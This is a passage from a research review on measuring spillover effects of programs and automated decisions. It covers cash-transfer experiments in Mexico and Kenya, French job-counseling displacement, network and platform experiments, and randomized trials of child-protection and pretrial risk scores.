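In the best-known experiments of this kind, people received cash or services according to fixed rules and lotteries, not AI decisions. Mexico's government introduced PROGRESA, which paid cash to poor families, in randomly chosen villages first, with the remaining villages as a comparison. Angelucci and De Giorgi (2009), in *Indirect Effects of an Aid Program*, found that consumption also rose among families in the chosen villages who were not poor enough to qualify. These families received more gifts and loans, and they saved less, presumably because they could now count on their neighbors in an emergency. An evaluation that covered only the recipients would have understated the program's effect.

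If the same ties work in reverse, stopping a family's benefit could also hurt people who would have borrowed from that family.

A much larger experiment took place in western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave more than 10,500 households about $1,000 each, roughly three quarters of what such a household spends in a year. Only households with thatched roofs were eligible, about a third of the total. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) covers 653 villages. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly. The team first randomly assigned clusters of neighboring villages to a high or low concentration of cash. They then randomly chose two thirds of the villages in the high-concentration clusters and one third in the others, and every eligible household in a chosen village got the money.

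Every eligible household in those villages received cash, so comparing villages combines the effect of a household's own cash with the effect of its neighbors' cash. Egger and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. They can estimate the effect on people who received nothing, meaning better-off households in all villages and poor households in villages not selected by the lottery.

About a year and a half after the payments began, the program had raised recipients' annual spending by $339 and non-recipients' by $335, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Both are increases of about 13 percent. An evaluator who compared the gains of the two groups would have found an effect of $4 and might have concluded that the program had failed.

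Unlike in Mexico, gifts do not seem to explain the gain, since the money passing between households barely changed. Recipients spent their cash nearby, local businesses took in more, and most of non-recipients' extra income came from wages. Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average.

The cash also crossed village boundaries. The average household lived within two kilometers of seven other villages, so the comparison villages were affected too. A simple comparison of villages put the recipients' gain at $294. The researchers got $339 by relating each household's spending to the amount of cash that reached its own village and those around it. They considered rings up to 20 kilometers out, but for nearly every outcome a statistical criterion kept only the cash within two kilometers. This method would miss any small gain shared by the whole region, because no village in the data would be unaffected.

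The estimate for non-recipients is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 23 percent. In *Reanalysis of Egger et al 2022*, Wiebe looked only at better-off households and found that cash in other villages seemed to help them more than cash in their own, which is odd if the gains come from local spending. A post on the World Bank blog Development Impact questions whether spillovers can be assumed to be similar for poor and better-off non-recipients, and criticizes the paper for making separate results for the two groups hard to find. The effect looks fairly certain to be positive, but the 13 percent figure should not be assumed to hold in other places.

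### Job seekers who lost their place

Spillovers can also cancel out a program's benefits. In France, the labor ministry paid private agencies to give intensive job counseling to graduates under 30 who had been out of work for about six months or more. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, sorted 235 local labor markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, a lottery assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered counseling (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent). A second lottery picked the individuals. About a third of those offered counseling enrolled.

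The table gives results after eight months for people who were not working at the start. The figures are percentage-point differences in the share who had found a job.

| Comparison | Fixed-term job of over six months | Any long-term job |
|---|---|---|
| Offered counseling, against others in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Not offered it, against areas without the program | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| Offered counseling, against areas without the program | +1.0 | +0.4 |

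An ordinary trial would have produced only the first row. Most of the 2.5-point gain in long-term jobs in that row exists because the comparison group did worse than it would have without the program. The estimates are noisy. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10 percent level, and neither the 1.3-point loss nor the net effects in the last row are statistically distinguishable from zero.

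Crépon and colleagues also estimate the program's effect per 1,000 people who took up the counseling. A comparison within the treated areas gives a gain of 57 long-term jobs, but a comparison with areas without the program gives 36. For every 1,000 participants there were also 2,300 untreated job seekers, and an estimated 48 of them missed out on a job because of the program. The net result is a loss of 12 jobs, though the researchers advise against taking this figure too seriously because zero is within the margin of error. The gains to participants had also disappeared by the twelfth month.

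If job seekers compete for a limited number of openings, displacement should grow as the program treats more of them. The trial could not detect this growth, perhaps because eligible graduates made up only 19 percent of young job seekers on average. Raising the share of graduates offered counseling from 25 to 75 percent therefore changed the situation of fewer than one in ten competitors. Displacement was clearer in weak labor markets, as the theory predicts, and, unexpectedly, among men. The researchers had no data on job seekers who were less educated or more recently out of work, some of whom may also have lost jobs to participants.

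This experiment is probably closer to many uses of risk scores than the cash trials are. When a score moves one family up a waiting list, another family moves down, so comparing the two in a trial overstates the first family's gain by including the second family's loss.

### Harm from the lottery itself

*Spillover Effects of Transfer Programs* (Baseler, Gazeaud and Snowberg, 2026) brings together experiments on how cash and in-kind transfers affect people who do not receive them. On average, the effects on their consumption and asset values are negligible. The payments in Kenya were far larger than those of most government programs, reaching about 16 percent of the local economy's annual output in the treated areas at their peak. The Kenyan result therefore need not contradict this average, but it is a poor guide to the effects of a typical program.

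The review also finds psychological harm that emerges in the longer term among households that lost a lottery within their own village, mainly those with the lowest consumption. It finds no such harm where an eligibility rule selects the recipients. Plausibly, people can accept that a neighbor with a thatched roof gets money when they do not, but find it hard to watch an equally poor neighbor win it in a lottery.

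This complicates the case for two-stage randomization. The design estimates spillovers from the untreated members of treated groups, and where the groups are villages, these people have lost a local lottery. If losing hurts them, researchers will measure a harm that the program would not cause once it selected people by a rule. Comparing winners with losers would also overstate the program's benefit. Suppose a transfer raises recipients' well-being by 3 points on some scale and losing the draw lowers other people's by 1. Researchers would measure a benefit of 4 points, 1 of which comes from the distress their lottery caused.

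Baseler and colleagues count this as a further advantage of randomizing whole clusters. The Kenya experiment did so and could still measure spillovers, because it varied how many villages in an area received cash while treating everyone eligible within a village the same way. The loss of precision described above is a burden on researchers instead of on the poorest people in the study.

A risk score follows a rule, but a family that cannot see the rule may experience the result as arbitrary, like a lottery, especially if a similar family next door gets a different answer. Whether families do experience automated decisions this way is an open question that none of these transfer experiments tested.

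### From giving benefits to taking them away

The trials suggest that effects on bystanders can be as large as effects on the people treated, and can be positive or negative. Researchers can use the same methods to study automated decisions with little change, but they can't assume the same effect sizes, because the trials tested programs that gave out benefits, while the harm at issue here comes from withdrawing them.

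Reversing the sign of the Kenyan result would not give a reliable estimate of the harm from lost payments. The cash there reached a third of the households in a treated village at about the same time, enough to raise local shops' revenue. A faulty data match might stop payments to a few families in a large town, with little effect on the shops. But within those families, a loss could do more damage than a gain of the same size does good. A household can spread a windfall over a year but has to make up a missed rent payment at once. An accusation of fraud may also cause shame and conflict that a cash trial would not measure.

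Even cash gifts can have mixed effects within a household. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Spillovers* reports on an experiment that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. Partners of people who got the larger payment were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job. The people who got it trusted their partners less and were less likely to say they were happy in the relationship, although households were no more likely to break up. Losing money would not necessarily make partners trust each other more. It is also hard to tell whether a partner's lower earnings count as harm, since the extra money may have let the partner choose to stop working.

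The study shows that researchers can measure effects on bystanders with a simple design. If participants live in separate households and do not affect each other, a lottery among individuals also randomizes what happens to the people they live with, so researchers only need to ask about those people. The same design would work for a trial of an automated system.

### What an agency can randomize

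No ethics board should let researchers wrongly stop people's benefits to see what happens to their children. But an agency that already plans to introduce a system can randomize the order in which districts get it. This *staggered rollout* adds no wrongful decisions to those the agency would have made anyway, and it lets the agency halt if results in the early districts are bad.

Suppose an agency plans to introduce a data-matching program in 40 districts, and a lottery assigns ten of them to start in each quarter of the year. In the first quarter, researchers compare ten districts that have the program with thirty that do not. In the second quarter they compare twenty with twenty, and in the third, thirty with ten. In the fourth quarter all 40 districts have the program, so no comparison is possible. Because each comparison uses districts in the same quarter, researchers will not mistake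 a recession or a cold winter for an effect of the program.

That leaves only nine months to follow the first group, which may be too short. The job gains in France had vanished after a year, and the psychological harm among lottery losers took time to emerge. An agency could leave longer gaps between the groups or hold back the last group until the results are in.

Forty districts is also a small number of clusters. With 1,000 households surveyed in each and a correlation of only 0.01 between households in the same district, the design effect is about 11, so the 40,000 households give about as much precision as 3,640 independent ones. Surveying the same households before the rollout would recover some of the lost precision, because researchers could then subtract existing differences between districts.

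Researchers also have to decide which households to survey. If the program stops payments to 2 percent of households and each loses $600, the average loss over all households is $12, which a survey could easily miss. To avoid this, researchers can run the program in the districts still waiting for it and record whom it would have flagged, without acting on the result. They can then compare flagged families with families that would have been flagged, and interview everyone in both groups, including relatives who lend money. If auditors check a sample of the flags the same way in both sets of districts, the study can also report wrongful stops separately from correct ones.

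A sample of flagged families alone would miss people who stop claiming out of fear, or who wait longer because officials are busy with flagged cases, so the agency also needs a sample drawn from all households. Before the program reaches the waiting districts, news of it may discourage people there from claiming, much as Secure Communities discouraged citizens even though it could not deport them. The study would then underestimate the harm. Effects can also spread between districts because families and offices have dealings across the borders. Researchers can leave a gap between the districts they compare, and EGAP recommends collecting data in such gaps as well, since people there may feel the effects without receiving the treatment.

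Agencies can also randomize protections. Some offices could have a caseworker check every match before a payment stops, or keep paying until the claimant has had a month to reply, while other offices follow the existing procedure. Nobody is treated worse than before, and if the check prevents wrongful stops, comparing households between the two groups of offices shows how much harm those stops were doing to the whole household. The agency could also use the French design, checking none of the matches in some offices, half in others and all of them in the rest, to find out whether the caseworkers' extra work delays help for everyone else.

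## Experiments on social networks and online platforms

Researchers can randomize households and district offices as groups because they have boundaries. Friendships don't divide people into separate groups, since friends have other friends, and on a large network these chains link nearly everyone. A researcher who insisted on groups that never affect each other might have to put the whole network into one group, leaving no other group for comparison.

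Online platforms record who is connected to whom and can run randomized experiments on millions of people, so much of the work on this problem comes from them. The experiments described here tested feeds, ads, video rankings and a reminder to vote. They show how to measure effects that spread from one person to another, but not how much stopping a claimant's benefit harms the claimant's friends.

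### Randomizing clusters of friends

In *Graph Cluster Randomization* ("graph" is the mathematical word for a network), Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) accept that some friendships will cross any boundary they draw. Their method has five steps.

1. Divide the network into clusters of people who have many ties to one another.
2. Toss one coin per cluster and give everyone in the cluster the same assignment.
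3. Choose a rule for who counts as living in a fully treated or fully untreated world. The strictest simple rule is that a person and all of their friends have the same assignment.
4. Calculate each person's chance of meeting the rule.
5. Keep the people who met it, and compare the treated with the untreated by using those chances in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator described earlier.

Assigning treatment by cluster makes the chances in step 4 much larger. With a separate fair coin for each person, the chance that someone and all ten of their friends are treated is 1 in 2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. If those eleven people fall into three clusters, with one coin per cluster, the chance is 1 in 8. Each person who meets the rule then stands in for 8 people instead of 2,048, so the estimate depends much less on the few who happen to meet it.

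A looser rule keeps more people in the analysis. Suppose the person's own cluster contains five of the friends, the other two clusters contain three and two, and the rule requires at least eight treated friends. The person's own cluster and the cluster with three friends must both be treated, so the person's chance of being kept rises to one in four. The looser rule adds some bias, because a person with eight treated friends may not respond quite like a person with ten. Ugander and colleagues think this bias can be worth accepting for a steadier estimate.

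Larger clusters are not always better, because they mean fewer coin tosses. Ugander and colleagues calculate the effect for people arranged in a ring, each friends only with the two people next to them. Clusters of three cut the variance of the estimate by 36 percent compared with tossing a coin for each person, but almost all of that reduction disappears with clusters of ten.

On general networks the difference can be far greater. When each person is assigned by a separate coin toss, the variance can grow exponentially with the number of friends people have. Ugander and colleagues prove that with suitable clusters the variance grows only in proportion to the number of friends, provided the network has what they call *restricted growth*. This means that the number of people within r + 1 steps of anyone is at most a fixed multiple of the number within r steps. Each of their clusters is the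 neighborhood of one person, and these people are chosen to be far apart in the network.

### Ties that cross between clusters

Real networks can be much harder to divide. In *Detecting Network Effects*, Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues report that when LinkedIn split its entire network into 1,000 clusters averaging about 44,000 members, only 36 percent of connections fell inside a cluster. If someone's contacts are spread over 20 clusters, the chance that all of them are treated is about one in a million, so the strict rule would discard almost everybody.

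LinkedIn's researchers instead compared everyone in the treated clusters with everyone in the untreated ones. This keeps the whole sample but leaves a bias, because people in treated clusters have untreated contacts and the reverse. Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, calculate the bias for a simple model:

Y_i = α + βZ_i + γs_i + noise

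Here β is the effect of a person's own treatment, s_i is the share of that person's contacts treated, and γ is the spillover when all of those contacts are treated. The effect of treating everyone is β + γ. An individual lottery estimates approximately β, and a cluster lottery estimates approximately β + ργ, where ρ is the average share of a person's contacts in the same cluster.

This example keeps the earlier assumption that a person's own flag causes two months of hardship and that flagging every contact adds one more. The individual lottery again measures two of the three months. The table shows how much a cluster lottery would measure using the clusters from LinkedIn's network, with ρ as the share of ties inside clusters.

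| Clusters | Average members | Ties inside clusters | Estimate (truth: 3 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,389 | 21% | 2.21 months |
| 3,000 | 14,631 | 29% | 2.29 months |
| 1,000 | 43,893 | 36% | 2.36 months |

Even with the largest clusters, the experiment misses nearly two thirds of the spillover. An agency that randomized by neighborhood would have the same problem if most relatives lived outside the claimants' neighborhoods.

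### Running both lotteries at once

Assigning treatment by person and assigning it by cluster give different estimates only if people affect each other, so comparing the estimates tests for interference. Saveski and colleagues first divide the network into clusters of equal size, then randomly assign each cluster to one of two experiments. In the first experiment, they randomly assign treatment to each person, and in the second, to each cluster as a whole. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, they reject the assumption of no interference.

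The test ran twice in 2016 on changes to the algorithm that ranks posts in LinkedIn's feed. A better feed leads people to like and share more, which gives their contacts more to read even if those contacts still have the old algorithm. The outcome measured was the number of visits in which a member engaged with the feed.

The first test covered 20 percent of members for two weeks and detected nothing. Its two experiments were the same size, but the standard error from the cluster lottery was almost nine times that from the individual one. The second test covered 36 percent of members for four weeks. After subtracting each member's earlier activity to reduce noise, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.21 with the individual lottery and 0.54 with the cluster lottery, on a scale LinkedIn did not disclose. The p-value for the difference was 0.048 with the subtraction and 0.26 without it.

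This is fairly weak evidence of interference in the feed, although the difference had the expected sign in both tests. (Pouget-Abadie and colleagues report the same p-value but give a different month and number of clusters.) The size of the spillover is even less certain. Only about a fifth of ties fell inside the clusters, so the simple model would imply a total effect about eight times the individual estimate, which is far too much to conclude from a difference that only just passed the test.

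A test may also fail to detect interference because the clusters are poor, meaning that they contain too few of people's contacts. In simulations by Pouget-Abadie and colleagues with 5 percent of contacts inside clusters, the test detected a spillover as large as the direct effect about 75 percent of the time. With 40 percent inside, it detected a spillover one-fifth that size 99.9 percent of the time. Poor clusters do not cause extra false alarms, so an agency with no map of its claimants' friendships could group them by street or school and still trust a positive result.

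But the test cannot detect harm that reaches everyone equally, such as delays at an overloaded appeals office, because both estimates leave it out.

Facebook's framework also runs the two lotteries side by side by default. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) explains that the loss of precision from clustering can outweigh the reduction in bias. LinkedIn later adopted a less demanding design, which it could run dozens of times a year, according to *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019). Each cluster is one person and their direct contacts, and the researchers measure how the contacts' treatment affects that person. This design would suit a study of bystanders, such as one measuring how relatives' benefits affect a grandmother, but it would miss effects that spread beyond direct contacts.

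### A reminder to vote and the friends of those who saw it

Researchers can sometimes measure spillovers without randomizing by cluster if the experiment is big enough. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook randomly assigned the 61 million US adults who visited the site to three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who had reported voting. About 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

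Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw no message. The message without pictures had no measurable effect.

This comparison captures almost none of the spillover, because 98 percent of users got the message with pictures and people in both groups had about the same number of friends who saw it. Bond and colleagues therefore compared friends of people who saw the message with friends of people in the control group. For each close friend who saw it, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Across all close friendships, this came to about 280,000 extra votes, compared with 60,000 from the direct effect.

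The ratio of more than four to one is rough. The direct effect has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The effect per close friend was just outside the range of −0.18 to 0.17 that chance would usually produce, and any error in it carries over to the 280,000. The researchers also call their cutoff for a close friend arbitrary. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting, even though such messages usually do less in high-stakes elections (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

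The average user had about 149 friends on the site, but the ten or so closest accounted for all of the detectable spillover in actual voting. So even a complete list of someone's online contacts could be a poor guide to who affects whom.

### Bounding a spillover when some ties are missing

Official files can leave out relatives who live elsewhere. If an analyst treats such a file as complete, the result looks more precise than it is.

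One response is to report a range. Suppose a man has two recorded relatives, neither of them flagged, and each flagged relative would add one month to his hardship. Based on his file, the spillover is zero. But people with similar lives and complete files have between two and four relatives, so he may have up to two unrecorded ones. The spillover is then between zero and two months, depending on how many unrecorded relatives are flagged.

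*Learning to Bound Spill-over Effect under Structural Uncertainty* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) automates this reasoning with neural networks. The method starts with people whose recorded ties seem reliable, such as long-standing members of a social network. For each person with doubtful records, one model generates possible sets of ties. These must stay close to the records and resemble the reliable group's ties so closely that a second model can't tell the two apart. A third model estimates the spillover for each set and must also fit the outcomes in the data. The lowest and highest estimates are the bounds.

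The method is meant for data in which no lottery decided who got treated, which is mostly what agencies have. It assumes that the data include everything that influences both who gets treated and how they fare. It also assumes that researchers can identify a group whose ties are recorded reliably, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge nobody can test. Families with complete files may differ from the rest because they have fewer relatives to leave out, in which case the true spillover could lie outside the bounds.

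So far the evidence comes from simulated and partly simulated data, where researchers can compare the bounds with a known answer. A range can still be enough for a decision. If even the lower bound implies serious harm to relatives, an agency can start checking matches by hand without knowing the exact figure.

### When an algorithm moves exposure from one person to another

People can affect each other without knowing each other. In an example from Facebook (2021), a food delivery app tests a feature that makes customers order faster. Customers with the feature take up the drivers, so the control group waits longer and the feature looks better than it is.

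A ranking algorithm creates this kind of competition for every slot it fills. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, studied Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video service on which creators pay to promote their videos. The company tested a new algorithm for choosing which promoted video to show by randomly assigning half of the creators to it, but their videos received 56 percent of the showings.

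If every showing earned one "like" under either algorithm, the treated creators would get about 27 percent more likes than the others (56/44 ≈ 1.27), but giving the new algorithm to every creator would add no likes, because the number of showings would stay the same. The algorithm also sent treated videos to different kinds of viewers, so any difference in likes partly reflected who was watching.

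To find the true effect, the researchers split the viewers and creators into three separate markets. One used only the new algorithm, one used only the old, and in the third they repeated the ordinary experiment. For one outcome, the ordinary comparison showed a significant improvement, while the comparison between separate markets showed a significant loss. The ordinary test was properly randomized, but it would have led the company to adopt a worse algorithm.

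Separate markets leave each viewer with fewer videos to choose from and each experiment with fewer people. Zhan and colleagues therefore built a statistical substitute. One model predicts which of the competing videos fills a slot, and another predicts how the viewer responds. Together they simulate what would happen if every creator had the new algorithm and if none did. The results were close to those from the separate markets on all three outcomes measured.

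A child protection agency that tried a new risk score on half of its families could make the same mistake, since the two halves compete for investigators' visits. The statistical substitute would require a record of every family waiting each time the agency assigned a visit. But if district offices have their own families and staff, they are already separate markets, and rolling out the score by district may be easier than what Weixin did.

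Platforms show each ad to the people they predict will respond, so two versions of an ad reach different audiences even in a randomized test. In *Algorithm or Creative?*, Pal and Susarla (2026) separated the effect of an ad's content from the effect of the algorithm's choice of audience in a campaign on Meta, the company that owns Facebook. One group of users was eligible for the ordinary ad and another for a version with a phrase aimed at women. For a third group, the delivery algorithm received the data for the women's version, but the users saw the ordinary ad.

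The data alone raised women's share of the ad's showings by 2.07 percentage points. Making the phrase visible lowered it by 0.68 points, for a net rise of 1.39. Researchers testing only two versions would have seen just the net rise and attributed it to the wording, understating the algorithm's effect by about a third. These results come from a single week-long campaign, so the effects may not be the same size in others. The design also requires the algorithm to reach the same audience in the third group as it does for the real women's version, which researchers can check.

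If women's share of an ad's showings rises, everyone else's share must fall. That is harmless for most products, but Pal and Susarla cite earlier research in which a gender-neutral ad for careers in science and technology went disproportionately to men. The women who did not see it were bystanders with no way of knowing they had missed anything.

*Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (Du, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows with a six-person example that equal exposure would not guarantee equal effects. Group A is three mutual friends. Group B is two friends and a loner. A platform gives a benefit to one person in each group, choosing one of the two friends in group B. The benefit is worth one unit to the recipient and one to each of the recipient's friends, so the average gain is 1 in group A and 2/3 in group B. If the benefit is replaced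 with a wrongful flag, the two groups have identical error rates, but group A suffers 50% more harm.

The result depends on how the harm spreads. Suppose the share of a person's friends who are flagged matters, rather than the number. Each unflagged member of group A then has one flagged friend out of two and suffers half a unit. Group A's average harm falls to 2/3, the same as in group B. Comparing flag rates cannot show which case applies.

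### People who never signed up

A platform's own experiments leave out non-users because they have no accounts to randomize. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured the effect on non-users in a study of more than 1,000 US college students. They asked students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to quit together. Some students would later receive a real offer based on their answers, so lying could cost them money. *Product market traps in social media*, a 2026 policy brief by Bursztyn and colleagues, reports the average values.

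| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users want to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users want if others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

The first row compares using TikTok with being left out while others use it. This is the usual way to value a free product, and it suggests that TikTok benefits its users. In the terms used for benefit flags, it is a direct effect when nearly everyone is treated. The third row gives the total effect, a loss of $24. Subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves a spillover of about −$79. On this rough calculation, a student who quit alone would be $79 worse off than on a campus where nobody had TikTok.

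Non-users were willing to pay even more than users to have the platforms removed. Among non-users, 83 percent would pay something to remove TikTok from campus for four weeks, and 56 percent would pay to remove Instagram. Users who wished a platform didn't exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, a reason which 76 percent gave for Instagram and 40 percent for TikTok.

The sample includes only college students, who may care more than most people about what their classmates are doing, and four weeks without an app is not the same as a world without it. The answers are also partly inconsistent. About 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. This inconsistency does not affect the finding that non-users are harmed. By comparison, only 5 percent would rather live without a maps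 app. Asking only TikTok's users what their own access was worth would have shown a benefit of $55 each and missed the harm to non-users.

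## Trials of risk scores given to caseworkers and judges

Only a few public agencies have run experiments like these on decisions about families and defendants. In each experiment, a statistical model gave officials a *risk score*, a number that predicts a bad outcome such as a child's removal from home or a new crime, but the officials still made the decisions.

Raji and Liu argue that researchers should evaluate a risk score as an intervention, by comparing outcomes with and without it. An accurate score may change nothing if officials ignore it or already know what it summarizes. A score can also help people for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, which is roughly what happened in a trial in Colorado.

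### The child protection trial

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 children reported to a large Colorado county for suspected abuse or neglect between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers read the new reports and chose about 30 percent of the families for a visit from an investigator. The other families often never learned they had been reported.

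For roughly half of the households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. A type of logistic regression trained on about 500,000 past records produced the score, which predicted the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. That chance was under 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20. The model mostly used the household's past dealings with child protection. It did not use race or the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all of the information it did use. They did not have to consult the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

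If one child later enters foster care and another does not, the model gives the first child the higher risk score about 76 percent of the time.

To find out whether the score made children safer, Grimon and Mills matched the children to statewide hospital records. They counted five kinds of visit: urgent visits, injuries, emergency visits that ordinary care could have prevented, deliberate injuries, and visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment. They put the counts on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index". They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old problem.

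When teams could see the score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent and the harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored about 0.34 standard deviations worse than the other children.

Teams that saw the score chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 percent otherwise. Teams that saw the score also mentioned siblings and custody somewhat more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new in the report.

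They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favored the algorithm, this rule did no better than workers who could see the score. It would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than workers chose on their own.

### How certain the benefit is

An earlier version of the paper reports somewhat larger effects, a 29 percent fall in injury admissions and a 0.061 fall in the harm index (95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to 0.12). These results cover only the 3,431 children reported in the first year, which left time for hospital visits to occur. The researchers had not planned this restriction or the way they combined the five outcomes. With all 4,681 children, the estimated fall in the index is 0.049, and the interval just includes zero. The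 benefit is probably real, but it could be much smaller than the headline figure.

Much of the result also depends on a small number of children. About 1.6 percent of the comparison children were among the most harmed 1 percent of the whole sample, compared with 0.5 percent of the children whose teams could see the score, a difference of roughly 20 children.

The gaps in harm between disadvantaged children (Black, Hispanic, female or low-income) and others shrank by about half, but none of the four changes was statistically significant on its own. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but with it they investigated both at similar rates. However, Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

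Grimon and Mills wanted siblings to have the same assignment, so they randomized mothers and gave each child the mother's result. But from March 2021, a mistake in the program caused it to randomize each child with no recorded mother separately. If any child in a group of siblings was assigned access to the score, the whole group got it. Three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of joining the comparison group, instead of one in two. The researchers corrected for these unequal exposure chances, a problem described earlier, by taking the number of siblings into account.

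Children with scores could also have gained at the expense of the others, since the same investigators visited both. Grimon and Mills found no evidence that comparison children did worse on days when more of the other families had scores, but the estimate in the earlier version is too imprecise to rule this out. If every other family had a score instead of none, a comparison child's harm index would rise by an estimated 0.039, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The upper end is more than twice the benefit to the children with scores. It is more convincing that teams investigated both groups at about the same rate, so the families with scores did not take visits away from the rest.

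### Results from other counties

Officials can also use scores later, after an investigator has visited and must decide whether maltreatment occurred. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, studied about a million investigations in 121 counties that adopted tools for this stage, comparing the year before adoption with the year after. Nearly all of these counties used a program that flags children whose predicted chance of another confirmed case within a year is above 50 percent. A flag usually leads a supervisor to review the file.

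After the risk-scoring tools were adopted, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points. Nationally, about one investigation in five confirms it. The fall was statistically significant for Black and Hispanic children but not for white children. Eiermann could not obtain the tools' scores and used a separate model to estimate each child's risk. Among the tenth of children at highest estimated risk, the share rose instead by 2.1 points. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average child in the study to come from a family on public assistance.

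The study is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. It has no comparison counties without a tool, so other changes around the same time could explain part of the result. The estimates for the ten risk groups average to a rise of about 0.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with an overall fall of 0.8 points. Because the agency itself makes the confirmations, an increase could mean that officials detected more abuse or that they became quicker to accuse parents.

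The tools were supposed to reduce repeat maltreatment, but there was no sign that they did. The share of children with another confirmed case within a year rose by 1.3 percentage points, though Eiermann warns against blaming the tools for the rise because of the results of a check that used a false adoption date.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors received a score, more of the highest-risk children entered foster care or got services, and fewer later reports of maltreatment followed. The trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Unlike in Colorado, the score led to more intervention, which may be right for a child in danger but also separates more parents from their children. The fall in later reports is hard to interpret because a child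 in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom people might report.

In Allegheny County, a tool for screening new reports narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home, according to a 2026 paper by Rittenhouse and coauthors.

### What caseworkers do with a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a tool that gives risk scores from 1 to 20, and it randomly chose which teams could see the scores.

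Caseworkers accepted scores that matched their own view and mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One described a 12 as "a very neutral number for me". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, often by saying that the model overweighted old history or had no information about the current report. In one case they decided against an investigation despite a score of 19. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and no statistical association between scores and decisions.

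A score that officials so rarely act on seems unlikely to cut injuries by a fifth. Some of the 207 reports had no score, so the two changes represent perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the scored reports. In the Colorado trial, the score appears to have kept about 1.1 percent of children out of the worst-harmed group. If teams there had changed their minds as rarely, a large share of those changes would have had to save a child from serious harm.

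The timing of the score may explain the difference. Douglas County's teams looked at it after discussing the report and reaching an initial decision. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw it before they deliberated, so it could influence the discussion without anyone having to admit they had changed their mind. The Douglas County recordings also come from the tool's early days, when some caseworkers said they had not read the training materials.

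### How one defendant's score can affect another's case

Judges also choose whether to follow a score. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analyzed the Dane County trial, in which one judge saw scores for every other case. They assumed no interference between defendants. Eiermann cites their conclusion that such tools may have "little overall impact" on officials' decisions.

All of the cases went through the same judge, however, which is how interference could arise. Raji and Liu describe this with a quantity J, the probability that a judge follows the score's recommendation when it differs from the judge's own view. In their first model, judges rely more on a tool that they see more often:

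J = b + a × (share of earlier cases with a score)

Here b is the judge's initial willingness to follow the score and a is the effect of familiarity. Suppose a judge would detain 20 percent of defendants without a score, the score recommends detaining 50 percent, b is 0.2 and a is 0.4. If half of the cases have scores, J is 0.4, and the score raises detention in those cases by 0.4 × 30 = 12 percentage points. If the county then adopts the score for every case, J rises to 0.6 and the effect becomes 18 points, so the trial would have underestimated the effect of full adoption by a third.

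The error can also go the other way. In a second model, judges follow the tool less as they see more high-risk scores, because they have limited capacity to act on them:

J = b − a × (share of earlier cases with a visible high-risk score)

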